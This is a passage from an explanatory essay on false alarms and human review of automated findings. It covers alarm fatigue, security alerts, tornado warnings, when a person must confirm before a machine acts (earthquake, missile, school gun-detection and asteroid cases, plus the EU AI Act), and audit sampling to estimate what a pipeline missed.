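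Real reviewers probably fall between the two in the table. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research suggests that people shift their criterion in response to an aid's diagnosis, but less than they should.

### Alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*). Monitors for the 461 patients produced more than 2.5 million alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. The 381,560 audible alarms averaged 187 a day per occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

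Four nurse scientists then checked all 12,671 alarms of six types that can indicate a dangerous heart rhythm.

| Alarm | Number | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular fibrillation | 158 | 32% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 87% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 95% |
| Pause in the heartbeat | 2,239 | 88% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | 1,260 | 97% |
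| All six | 12,671 | 89% |

One patient, whose heartbeat produced only a weak signal in most recording channels, caused 45% of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others must have been false too, so the high overall false-alarm rate isn't just due to this patient.

Many true alarms did not call for treatment either. The monitors raised 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, not counting those from one patient whose implanted device corrected the rhythm. Only 12 were for episodes that lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment in hospital. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, so the hospital couldn't simply switch this alarm off.

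Better settings would have prevented some of the alarms. A patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat set off an average of 211 alarms an hour during a six-day stay, partly because their heart rate hovered just above the standard limit of 130 and nobody had raised the limit. Staff had also switched on the monitor's pacemaker setting for only a third of the patients with pacemakers.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how nurses responded to them. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that evidence is lacking on how strongly the number of alarms affects alarm fatigue, and that researchers don't agree on how to measure that fatigue. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) reports that, among 70 German nurses, those who worked more than eight days a month did not have significantly more alarm fatigue than those who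 worked fewer. The study used a questionnaire, which can't show how quickly someone reacts to an alarm.

Christopher Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours to measure how quickly they responded to alarms (*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, 2015). Nurses responded more slowly if they had heard more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. This is some of the best field evidence that false alarms slow responses, but nurses with many alarms may also have been slower because they had more other work to do.

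### Alerts in security centres

Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 and interviewed 21 people who work in security operations centres, where analysts monitor computer networks for attacks. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one interviewee's estimate.

Most of these alerts turned out to be what one analyst called "benign triggers", where the tool correctly detects something that has a legitimate explanation. One tool, for example, looked for "drop table", a command attackers use to delete data. A customer sold a type of folding table called a drop table, and every sale set off the alert. Such alerts count as false alarms here because they still take up an analyst's time.

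The distinction may help explain why staff in an earlier study of security centres, by Faris Bugra Kokulu and colleagues, did not consider false positives a major problem. It also affects the remedy, because a more accurate detector won't remove benign triggers unless it also accounts for what is normal for that customer.

Some analysts who monitor networks for paying customers do the opposite of the adjusting reviewer in the table when they are uncertain. They told Alahmadi and colleagues that they passed on many doubtful alerts because they feared fines or looking incompetent. This makes a miss less likely but moves the work to the customer, who may then start to ignore the alerts. In 2013, the retailer Target's security team in Bangalore escalated a true malware alert to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action. The attackers went on to steal customers' credit card data.

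Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 analysts at a European security centre six cases built from the centre's own alarms. The analysts had to decide whether each alarm was true or false and explain why. Their decisions were right 83% of the time, but only 39% of the explanations gave the actual cause. Neither expertise nor confidence predicted how accurate the explanations were.

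An analyst who knows that most alarms are harmless can often be right without understanding the case, but could miss an attack that looks like a familiar false alarm. The study is small and covers one centre, but it suggests that a team should check its analysts' reasons as well as their verdicts.

### Conflicting evidence from tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. By this definition, about three-quarters of warnings are false. Researchers disagree about whether this false alarm rate makes people ignore warnings.

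In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms, after allowing for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%. The effect was about as large as that of warning time, so they concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

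Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done during a severe storm within the past month. The share of false alarms in a county predicted whether people had taken protective action, but not how common they thought false alarms were.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four surveys covering 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. Neither a county's share of false alarms nor its number of warnings predicted whether people there took protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

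The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Casualty records show real harm, but not whether the victims had heard a warning or ignored it. Survey respondents report their behaviour directly, but they may misremember it or describe what they would like to have done. Trainor and colleagues asked about recent storms because, they note, answers about hypothetical or long-past events are especially prone to bias.

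The official share of false alarms is also a poor measure of what people experience. Nobody tells residents that a warning was false, and a family that sees a violent storm may think the warning was correct even if no tornado touched down. In both surveys, people's impressions did not match their county's record. If people don't know the record, it must affect their behaviour in some other way, or the counties must differ in something the researchers didn't account for.

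None of this shows that false alarms are harmless in a control room. A household may get a few tornado warnings a year, each of which could mean the family is in danger, whereas an intensive care nurse hears dozens of alarms in a shift and usually learns within a minute that they were false.

### Which remedies work

A graded alert shows how likely an event is, for example with yellow for "possible" and red for "probable". In *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz (1988) tested such alerts on people who monitored numbers while doing a tracking task. The alerts helped them divide their attention between the two tasks and did not necessarily add to their mental load.

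People don't always make good use of the extra information in graded alerts. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Megan Bartlett and Jason McCarley (2017) gave volunteers an aid that was right 93% of the time. The volunteers performed about equally well with graded and yes-or-no advice, but far below what an ideal combination of their own judgement and the aid's would have achieved. Graded alerts may therefore be more useful for deciding what to look at first than for improving the judgement itself.

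Another remedy is to show people the evidence before the machine's answer. PRAIM's safety net did this by waiting until the radiologist had called a mammogram normal. *Who Goes First?* (Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) tested the order with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who had to record their own answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer first took no extra time. It seems to protect people from bad advice but also to make them resist good advice. It makes most sense where the machine's errors are hard to spot, or where a disagreement automatically goes to a second person.

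In Mackworth's experiments, volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not get worse. This is strong evidence for regular breaks during a dull watch with few events. The evidence is weaker for skilled work, since the specialist camera operators improved after the first hour and changing the reading order made no difference in breast-cancer screening. Shorter shifts can't solve the problem of rare targets, which affects even people who aren't tired.

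Practice with common targets can help people find rare ones. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers short bursts of pictures in which targets were common and told them whether each answer was right. When the volunteers went back to rare targets without feedback, they remained more willing to report a target, which helps people miss fewer targets but is likely to cause more false alarms. Test signals planted in real work can serve the same purpose as the practice bursts.

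Practice meant to reduce over-reliance has to include the machine's mistakes. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, found that people who had seen an aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. The researchers warned that this might not prevent all errors.

### Bainbridge's argument about lost practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest harder. Designers automate what they can and leave people to supervise the machine and take over in the most difficult cases, when it fails. But people lose skills they don't use, and an operator who has only been watching may not know enough about the current situation to act quickly. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention,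 may require the most investment in operator training.

She also warned that early automated plants depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have this experience. Reviewers of machine findings could face the same problem, because a new analyst who sees only the alerts that software couldn't settle has little chance to learn what ordinary activity looks like.

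In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported possible signs that doctors had lost skill after four Polish centres introduced AI that marks growths in the bowel during an examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed, so the study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline.

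If it did, a few months were enough to weaken the skills of experienced doctors. Teams could have reviewers judge some cases without the machine's output, including ordinary cases that it would normally close. This would take up some of the reviewers' time, and there is little evidence on how many such cases a reviewer needs to stay in practice.

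## When a person must confirm before anything is done

Even an experienced reviewer takes time to check a finding, and in an emergency the delay can do more harm than the mistakes that checking prevents. Whether a machine should act on a finding without confirmation depends mainly on how much time there is, how much harm a wrong action would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the reviewer has evidence that doesn't come from the machine.

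### Weighing the delay against the mistakes

A rough calculation shows how these conditions combine. Let p be the probability that a finding is real, and let H be the harm that remains from acting on a false one after people have undone what they can. Let s be the share of actions on false findings that a person would stop, let D be the average harm when the check delays or blocks action on a real finding, and let c be the cost of the check.

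If the machine acts alone, the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. If a person checks first, it is (1 − p) × (1 − s) × H + p × D + c. The check is therefore worthwhile if:

(1 − p) × s × H > p × D + c

Suppose 10% of findings are false, acting on a false finding does 100 units of harm, a person would stop 80% of these wrong actions, and each check takes effort equivalent to 1 unit of harm. Checking then prevents an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 units of harm per finding, or 7 after subtracting the effort. Delay does harm only when a finding is true, which is 90% of the time, so the check is worthwhile if the average harm from delaying action on a true finding is below 7 ÷ 0.9, or about 7.8 units.

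If people could undo most of the damage and H fell to 10, the check would prevent only 0.8 units of harm, too little to justify it. The check would also not be justified if the person saw only the machine's verdict, with no independent evidence. If that person stopped just 5% of wrong actions, the check would prevent 0.5 units of harm.

A team can estimate p from the precision of past findings, but H and D are often guesses. To measure s, the team has to see how people respond to findings it knows are false.

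Failing to act can also cause irreversible harm, and that harm belongs in D. *RevolIACT* gives the example of gamma-ray bursts, whose high-energy emission is brightest in the first minutes. If no telescope is watching by then, astronomers can't make the observation later.

The machine can often take an easily reversed step immediately and leave the rest to a person.

### Following up supernovae with and without a person

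The Bright Transient Survey uses the Zwicky Transient Facility's alerts to find and classify bright supernovae. Rehemtulla and colleagues describe how supernova 2023tyk went from discovery to published classification with no human action. The alert passed a filter, and a model called BTSbot classified it as a genuine bright transient. Software reported it to the Transient Name Server, the official public register, and requested a spectrum from a robotic 60-inch telescope at Palomar in California. Another program processed the spectrum, and a model called SNIascore classified the supernova as type Ia, the kind astronomers use to measure cosmic distances. Software then posted the classification to the register.

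More than 200 other type Ia supernovae have since gone through the same process. SNIascore's result goes out automatically only if the supernova is type Ia and the model's confidence is high.

A mistake here does limited harm. A wrong request wastes an observation on a fairly small telescope, and astronomers can correct a wrong classification, although others may have relied on it in the meantime. Rehemtulla and colleagues still want high precision to be a priority in automatic follow-up, because telescope time is scarce. The survey took more than five years of operation to reach full automation.

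In the GOATS demonstration of February 2026, people chose every target from the filtered Rubin alerts. Soraisam and colleagues selected the first one within 7 minutes of the alert and had sent requests to all the participating telescopes within 34 minutes. Speed was not their main goal, and the delay probably did little harm because a supernova usually stays bright for weeks.

The people also made changes that a simple automatic trigger might not have made. They cancelled one request to use a setting that covered more wavelengths. On the second night, they cancelled another because they had found a brighter target for the same telescope. Both changes were easy because the observations had not yet started.

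The software classified one object as most likely a type Ib/c supernova, but the result was uncertain. Soraisam and colleagues noticed that the spectrum matched an unusual type Ia particularly well, and that the object's brightness seemed to peak twice, as it often does in type Ia supernovae. The brightness record was independent evidence, since the software had used only the spectrum. If the software had published its result automatically, it might have reported the wrong type.

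Minutes matter more for very young supernovae, which change quickly. A version of BTSbot designed for nearby explosions discovered supernova 2025qtt and requested observations from the Swift space telescope, and Swift began observing 6 minutes later. If people had first spent 7 minutes choosing the target, as in the GOATS demonstration, the request would have gone out later than the observations actually began.

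Rubin combines the two approaches when it interrupts its survey for an urgent event elsewhere, such as a burst of gravitational waves. According to *The Rubin Observatory Target-of-Opportunity System in the First Year of Operations*, software triggers the observations if an alert meets set criteria, and an advisory committee can approve exceptions. In a July 2025 test, a simulated event interrupted the planned observations without human intervention.

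Alerts that fall outside the automatic criteria have taken longer. In November 2025, gravitational-wave observatories announced a possible merger involving an object lighter than the Sun, their first public candidate of this kind. It did not meet the automatic criteria, and the software that assesses alerts was not running at the time. The committee supported a search, and staff entered the alert by hand about 58 hours after the detection. The paper doesn't say how much of the delay came from making the decision, but it reports that nobody in the early campaigns had the authority to settle on a plan, although many people had the expertise to contribute. It recommends naming who decides at each step and giving staff a way to stop observations triggered by a mistaken alert.

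### Earthquake warnings leave no time to ask

ShakeAlert, the earthquake early-warning system for the US West Coast, has to act within seconds. An earthquake sends out fast, fairly weak P waves, followed by slower S waves that shake the ground harder. When several seismometers detect the P waves, software estimates the earthquake's location and size. If the expected shaking is strong enough, the software sends warnings to phones ahead of the S waves.

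S waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second. If a warning reaches phones 10 seconds after an earthquake starts, the S waves have covered about 35 kilometres, and people farther away get some warning. If a seismologist spent another 30 seconds checking the data, the waves would have covered 140 kilometres, and most of the people in danger would already have felt them.

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada. Phones sounded as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area. The US Geological Survey, which runs the system, deleted the event and confirmed that there had been no earthquake.

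A seismologist checking each warning could probably have stopped this one, but would also have delayed every real one. The harm was small, since people mostly had to take cover for a moment. In the formula, D is high and H is low, so automatic warnings make sense even though they are sometimes wrong.

People can still control such a system by deciding in advance how many seismometers must agree and how strong the expected shaking must be before it acts. They can also set a separate threshold for each automatic action. A railway can slow its trains with little disruption and speed them up again a minute later, but a factory that takes days to restart might need stronger evidence before it shuts down.

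### Missile warnings that people rejected

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so people have some minutes to check a warning. A mistaken nuclear launch would be catastrophic, and nobody could call the missiles back. People have rejected false alarms on at least three occasions.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters and other US command posts showed a large Soviet attack. Data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Fighter aircraft took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of missiles.

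On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip put false missile counts into messages to several command posts. The numbers kept changing and differed between posts. Bomber crews started their engines while officers again checked the sensors, which showed no missiles. The fault returned three days later.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system signalled one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported the warnings as a false alarm. He later told David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* that he had doubted anyone would start a war with only five missiles. The satellite had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of rocket engines.

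The American officers had much better evidence than Petrov because they could check the screens against the sensors that supplied them, independently of the faulty computers. Petrov at first had only his knowledge of how an attack would probably look and his doubts about a new system. Soviet ground radar could have confirmed an attack, but only once the missiles had risen above the horizon. US planners call it "dual phenomenology" when an attack must be confirmed by two kinds of sensor that work in different ways, such as heat-sensing satellites and radar. Sunlight on clouds can cause false alarms from the satellites but not from radar.

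Base rates also support Petrov's reasoning. Suppose a warning system produces one false alarm a year and the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. Before considering other evidence, an officer should assume that an alarm is about 1,000 times as likely to be false as real.

These cases are strong evidence against letting a machine launch missiles by itself. But they can't show how well the officers would have recognised a real attack, because someone who dismissed every alarm would have had the same record.

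In both American cases, the military took preliminary steps while it waited for confirmation. It could reverse these steps by recalling the fighters and switching off the bombers' engines. However, an adversary may notice such preparations and respond, so even a reversible step can be dangerous.

### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use software from Omnilert to look for guns in camera images. On the evening of 20 October 2025, the software flagged a Kenwood High School student who had been holding a bag of chips and was waiting with friends after football practice. Reviewers cancelled the alert, but armed police still came. According to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, officers approached with guns drawn, detained four teenagers and searched one of them.

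The table follows the timeline in a joint statement published by Baltimore County Public Schools (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department official review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
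| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

The first human check did not stop the alert. Omnilert told CBS News that its staff received an image that closely resembled a gun and forwarded it to the school system within seconds. The second check worked as intended. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, the superintendent explains that a person must verify a threat before the emergency response begins. But this rule applied only to the official procedure. The principal could still phone the police, and did so 11 minutes after the cancellation.

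Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated the incident. The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reports that 15 people received the notification, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and zoomed in on the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal tried to contact safety staff and reported not noticing the cancellation until after police had cleared the school grounds.

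The students' lawsuit describes the principal's role differently. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports that the suit alleges the principal overrode the cancellation, and that the responding officers had the image but did not look at it before drawing their guns. No court has yet tested these claims, whereas the inspector general carried out an investigation. If the principal missed the message, the software needs to display cancellations more clearly, but if the principal knew about it, the school system needs a clearer rule about who can overrule the reviewers.

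Either way, authority was unclear. Baltimore County Public Schools says that staff outside the review team receive notifications only "for awareness purposes". Yet the alert showed the principal a possible gunman at the school, and few people would feel free to do nothing after seeing that. The school system expected principals to work directly with central safety staff. It told investigators that it had trained them in person, but it had no attendance records to prove it.

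Communication with the police also failed. One police official had helped cancel the alert, and others had received the notification, but the precinct still sent officers to respond to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Someone at the precinct could have asked whether the report came from an Omnilert alert and checked its status.

The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, having everyone view them in the Omnilert app, and training senior staff and police twice a year. It would also help if a cancellation appeared on the image itself, so that anyone looking at it would see that the alert had been cancelled.

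Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled. That rule would have prevented this incident, but making it absolute would be risky because reviewers can also cancel a real alert. A safer rule would let a principal call the police but require the principal to tell them that trained reviewers had seen no gun. Officers could then approach more cautiously.

The case for human review is still strong. The Banner reported that the software had produced thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Without reviewers, police would have responded needlessly at least 99 times for every justified response. The students' lawyer says there are 12 false alarms a day across the county. At that rate, two-minute reviews would take each reviewer less than half an hour a day.

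A two-minute wait for confirmation can still be too long. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots within 17 seconds, killing another student and then himself. The school also used Omnilert, but Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports that the software missed the gun because it was not visible to the cameras running the detection. Even a correct alert at the first shot would have left too little time for a review. If a gun is visible before any shots are fired, a school could lock some doors automatically and call armed police only after a reviewer confirms the threat. Locking the doors could frighten students, but staff could open them again within minutes.

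### Written limits for asteroid warnings

The principal at Kenwood High School had to decide under pressure what an alert required, but astronomers who watch for dangerous asteroids have agreed on this in advance. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, issues warnings. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, a group of space agencies, considers how to deflect an asteroid. Their published criteria set different thresholds for different steps.

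| Step | Probability of impact | Size of asteroid | Time until impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 metres | No limit |
| Start preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 metres | Within 20 years |
| Start planning a space mission | Over 1% | Over 50 metres | Within 50 years |

A warning causes little disruption, so the thresholds for issuing one are low. If the probabilities are well calibrated, about 99 of every 100 warnings issued at 1% will be false alarms, and the network accepts this. Preparing an evacuation disrupts people's lives and can start fairly late, so it requires a higher probability. A space mission takes many years to plan and build, so planning can start earlier and at a lower probability, but only for larger asteroids.

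Astronomers first used these criteria in earnest for asteroid 2024 YR4, which a telescope in Chile discovered on 27 December 2024. By late January 2025, the probability that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 had passed 1%, and its estimated size was 40 to 90 metres. The network issued a warning on 29 January. NASA's estimate of the probability peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, then fell to 0.004% by 24 February as new observations came in.

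The rise didn't mean anything had gone wrong. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross the Earth's path somewhere along a line 1.2 million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the probability of a hit is about 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the probability rises to about 3%. In most cases, further observations show that the line misses the Earth, and the probability drops to almost zero. A team that explains this pattern in its first warning is less likely to cause alarm when the probability rises.

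The criteria were harder to apply to a space mission. The estimated size ran from below the 50-metre limit to well above it, because a small, bright asteroid can look the same as a large, dark one. The advisory group met in Vienna in early February and decided to wait for more data. With almost eight years left, waiting a few weeks did little harm. The James Webb Space Telescope later put the size at about 60 metres, but by then an impact in 2032 was practically impossible. Written criteria should therefore also cover what to do when a measurement is too uncertain to show whether the true value is above or below a limit.

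NASA, the European Space Agency and a group in Italy each calculate impact probabilities with their own software. This protects against a programming error in one system, but less so against faulty observations, because all three rely on largely the same ones.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include some that sort emergency calls or decide how urgently patients need care. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

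These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as sorting emergency calls, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

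Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm such a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines why oversight often fails in practice and discusses 12 common assumptions that the EDPS considers mistaken or misleading. The paper does not interpret the law, but several of the assumptions concern abilities that Article 14 says overseers must have.

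| What Article 14 says overseers must be able to do | Related assumption that EDPS questions | One of its examples |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Explanations improve oversight | In an experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong advice with a simple explanation led to worse treatment choices |
| Stay aware that they may rely on the system too much | Automation does not influence human judgement | Police in Durham, England, frequently followed a tool's predictions of who would reoffend |
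| Disregard or override the output | Overseers have the means to override the system | At Polish job centres, some managers discouraged or banned changes to the software's decisions |
| Intervene or stop the system | Overseers are able to take over | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television show when it killed a pedestrian in 2018 |

Oversight could still fail for reasons outside a developer's control, even if the developer provides a stop button and a clear manual. EDPS therefore also looks at working conditions. It wants overseers to have enough time for each review, whereas Article 14 sets no minimum time. It also wants employers to ensure that nobody fears punishment for overriding the machine.

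Even people with the power to intervene may have reasons not to. Between 2016 and 2019, an Australian system called Robodebt compared tax records with what welfare recipients had reported, and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees were responsible for checking the notices, but many passed them without a proper review because they had targets for the number issued. In the formula, s was close to zero, even though a person was formally in charge.

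The EDPS also warns against using human oversight to justify a poor system, or blaming the overseer when something goes wrong. When an overseer misses an alert, it suggests asking why the system produced so many alerts and whether the procedures were adequate. The same approach makes sense for the Kenwood principal, who received an alarming picture and a cancellation that was easy to overlook.

An organisation could meet the formal requirements without knowing whether its overseers stop any mistakes. EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Officers may have agreed so often because the recommendations were nearly always right, or because they approved whatever appeared on the screen. To tell the difference, an auditor would need to know how often officers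 followed the system when it was wrong.

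## Finding out what the pipeline missed

A team that reviews machine findings, like the auditors of VioGén, can't tell from its records how many errors went unnoticed. In the running example, the stricter threshold flags 460 of 1,000,000 events a day, and reviewers confirm that 60 of those are important. Reviewers don't judge the other 999,540, so the records don't show that 40 of them were important too.

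### Verdicts on only some of the cases

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues described this in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their example. A court finds out whether a defendant would come back for the hearing only if the judge releases them. Researchers who want to test a program that would have released some of the jailed defendants therefore lack the outcomes they need most.

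Medicine has an older version of the problem, called "verification bias", which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. Doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who seem likely to have the disease, so a study that counts only those patients can misjudge how accurate a cheaper test is.

The records in the running example alone are consistent with any recall from almost zero to 100%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which researchers can narrow that range. Among cases with the same recorded data, the choice of which ones to check must be unrelated to the outcome. Every kind of case must also have had some chance of being checked.

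Judges often break the first condition, because they see things in court that the data leave out. Software that selects findings by score usually meets it, since it has only the recorded data. But a fixed threshold breaks the second condition, because an event below it has no chance of review. Statisticians often correct a lopsided sample by giving more weight to the groups it under-represents. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this fails for cases people find so easy to dismiss that they never enter the labelled data, which leaves nothing to weight.

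Lakkaraju and colleagues use the fact that some judges release many more defendants than others. If judges receive similar cases, the outcomes from a lenient judge's cases can help researchers estimate how a stricter program would have done. A monitoring team could copy this by lowering its threshold for a few randomly chosen hours.

### How retraining can entrench a blind spot

Suppose 70 of the 100 important events a day are of a familiar kind and 30 are of a new kind. The model flags 56 of the familiar ones and 4 of the new ones. Reviewers confirm all 60, and the team uses their verdicts to train the next model. The new kind makes up 30% of important events but only 7% of the confirmed examples.

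The problem gets worse if the team labels everything it did not escalate as unimportant, which it may do because training also needs examples of unimportant events. Then 26 of the 30 new events enter the training data with the wrong label. A model retrained on this data will tend to classify such events as unimportant and may flag fewer than four. Measured against these labels, the old model would even seem to have perfect recall, because it flagged every event labelled "important". After retraining, precision could rise while recall falls, and the team would see only the change in precision.

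*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated a similar situation, modelled on a child-maltreatment hotline where staff learn the outcomes only of reports they investigate. The researchers trained several models on only the investigated cases and tested them on all cases. Every method did worse than when it had outcome labels for all cases, except one that only predicted the staff's decisions, which are recorded for every report. The drop was especially large for the learning-to-defer method of Madras and colleagues.

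### How little a random sample can show

People can look for important events that the pipeline missed by checking an audit sample of the events it rejected. Only about one rejected event in 25,000 is important, so a random sample of 1,000 has a 96% chance of containing no important events.

Finding no important events in a random sample of rejected ones is only weak evidence that the pipeline missed few. If a share p of the rejected events is important, the chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the "rule of three". If none of 1,000 sampled events is important, the 95% upper bound on p is about 0.3%, or about 3,000 misses a day. The reviewers found 60 important events, so recall could still be as low as 2%.

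Larger samples help, but slowly. The team in the example can do 500 reviews a day and has 460 findings to check, which leaves 40 reviews for auditing.

| Rejected events checked | Time needed at 40 a day | Chance of finding none | Misses a day still possible if none is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 days | 96% | 3,000 |
| 14,600 | 1 year | 56% | 205 |
| 30,000 | 2 years | 30% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 7 years | 2% | 30 |

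Reviewers' mistakes also matter more than usual. If they wrongly mark one unimportant event in 1,000 as important, a sample of 1,000 will contain one such mistake on average. Scaling up to the whole rejected stream turns that mistake into 1,000 nonexistent misses a day, so a second person should check every miss that an audit finds. Reviewers are just as likely to make the opposite error and dismiss an important event, since people tend to overlook targets that rarely appear.

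### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

An audit can find more misses if it concentrates on events that were almost flagged. The looser threshold from the running example can define this group. It would have flagged 9,634 of the events that the stricter threshold rejects, including 35 of the 40 misses. Suppose the team spends 900 of its 1,000 audit reviews on this group and 100 on events below the looser threshold.

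| | Near the threshold | Far below it |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected events | 9,634 | 989,906 |
| Important events among them | 35 | 5 |
| Events checked | 900 | 100 |
| Important events the audit should find | 3.3 | 0.0005 |
| Rejected events that each checked event represents | 10.7 | 9,899 |

The chance of finding at least one miss rises from 4% to 97%. The team can't simply add up what it finds, because it checked the two groups at different rates. It has to scale up each group separately:

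Estimated misses = sum over groups of (events in group × misses found / events checked)

If the reviewers find three misses near the threshold and none far below it, the estimate is 9,634 × 3 / 900, or about 32 misses. For the group near the threshold, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 94. This is wide but far more useful than an upper bound of 3,000.

The drawback is that the team now knows less about events far below the threshold. The reviewers found no misses in 100 of these events, but there could still be almost 30,000 among all 989,906. If they had found just one, the estimate would have been 9,899 higher. The total of 32 is therefore reliable only if the model rarely gives important events a very low score.

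An audit that samples only events scored near the threshold can miss a model's blind spots. If the early Rubin model gave variable stars scores close to zero, such an audit would have missed most of them too. It helps to choose part of the sample by something other than the model's score, such as an anomaly score, the type of sensor or a different model's output. A model's ratings of its own answers are a poor substitute because they often fail to pick out its errors. Events that a muting rule removes before scoring need their own sample because they have no score.

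### Testing discarded documents in lawsuits

Lawyers have used audit samples of this kind for years. During the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side has to give the other the relevant documents. There can be millions of documents, so software ranks them and lawyers read only the top of the list. In an "elusion test", they then read a random sample of the rest to estimate how many relevant documents the search missed.

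*Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), one of the first cases in which an American judge approved the use of software to pick out relevant documents, involved about three million emails. The plan included checking 2,399 randomly chosen discarded documents. Even if none of them had been relevant, by the rule of three there could still have been up to about 3,750 relevant documents among three million.

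The test assumes that the reader can recognise a relevant document, but a reader who knows that the software discarded it may be too quick to agree. A 2018 court order in an antitrust case over chicken prices dealt with this by mixing three groups of documents: 500 that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant, and 2,000 the software had excluded. The expert who checked them was not told which group each document came from. Mixing the groups also allowed the reviewers' misses to be estimated separately from the software's.

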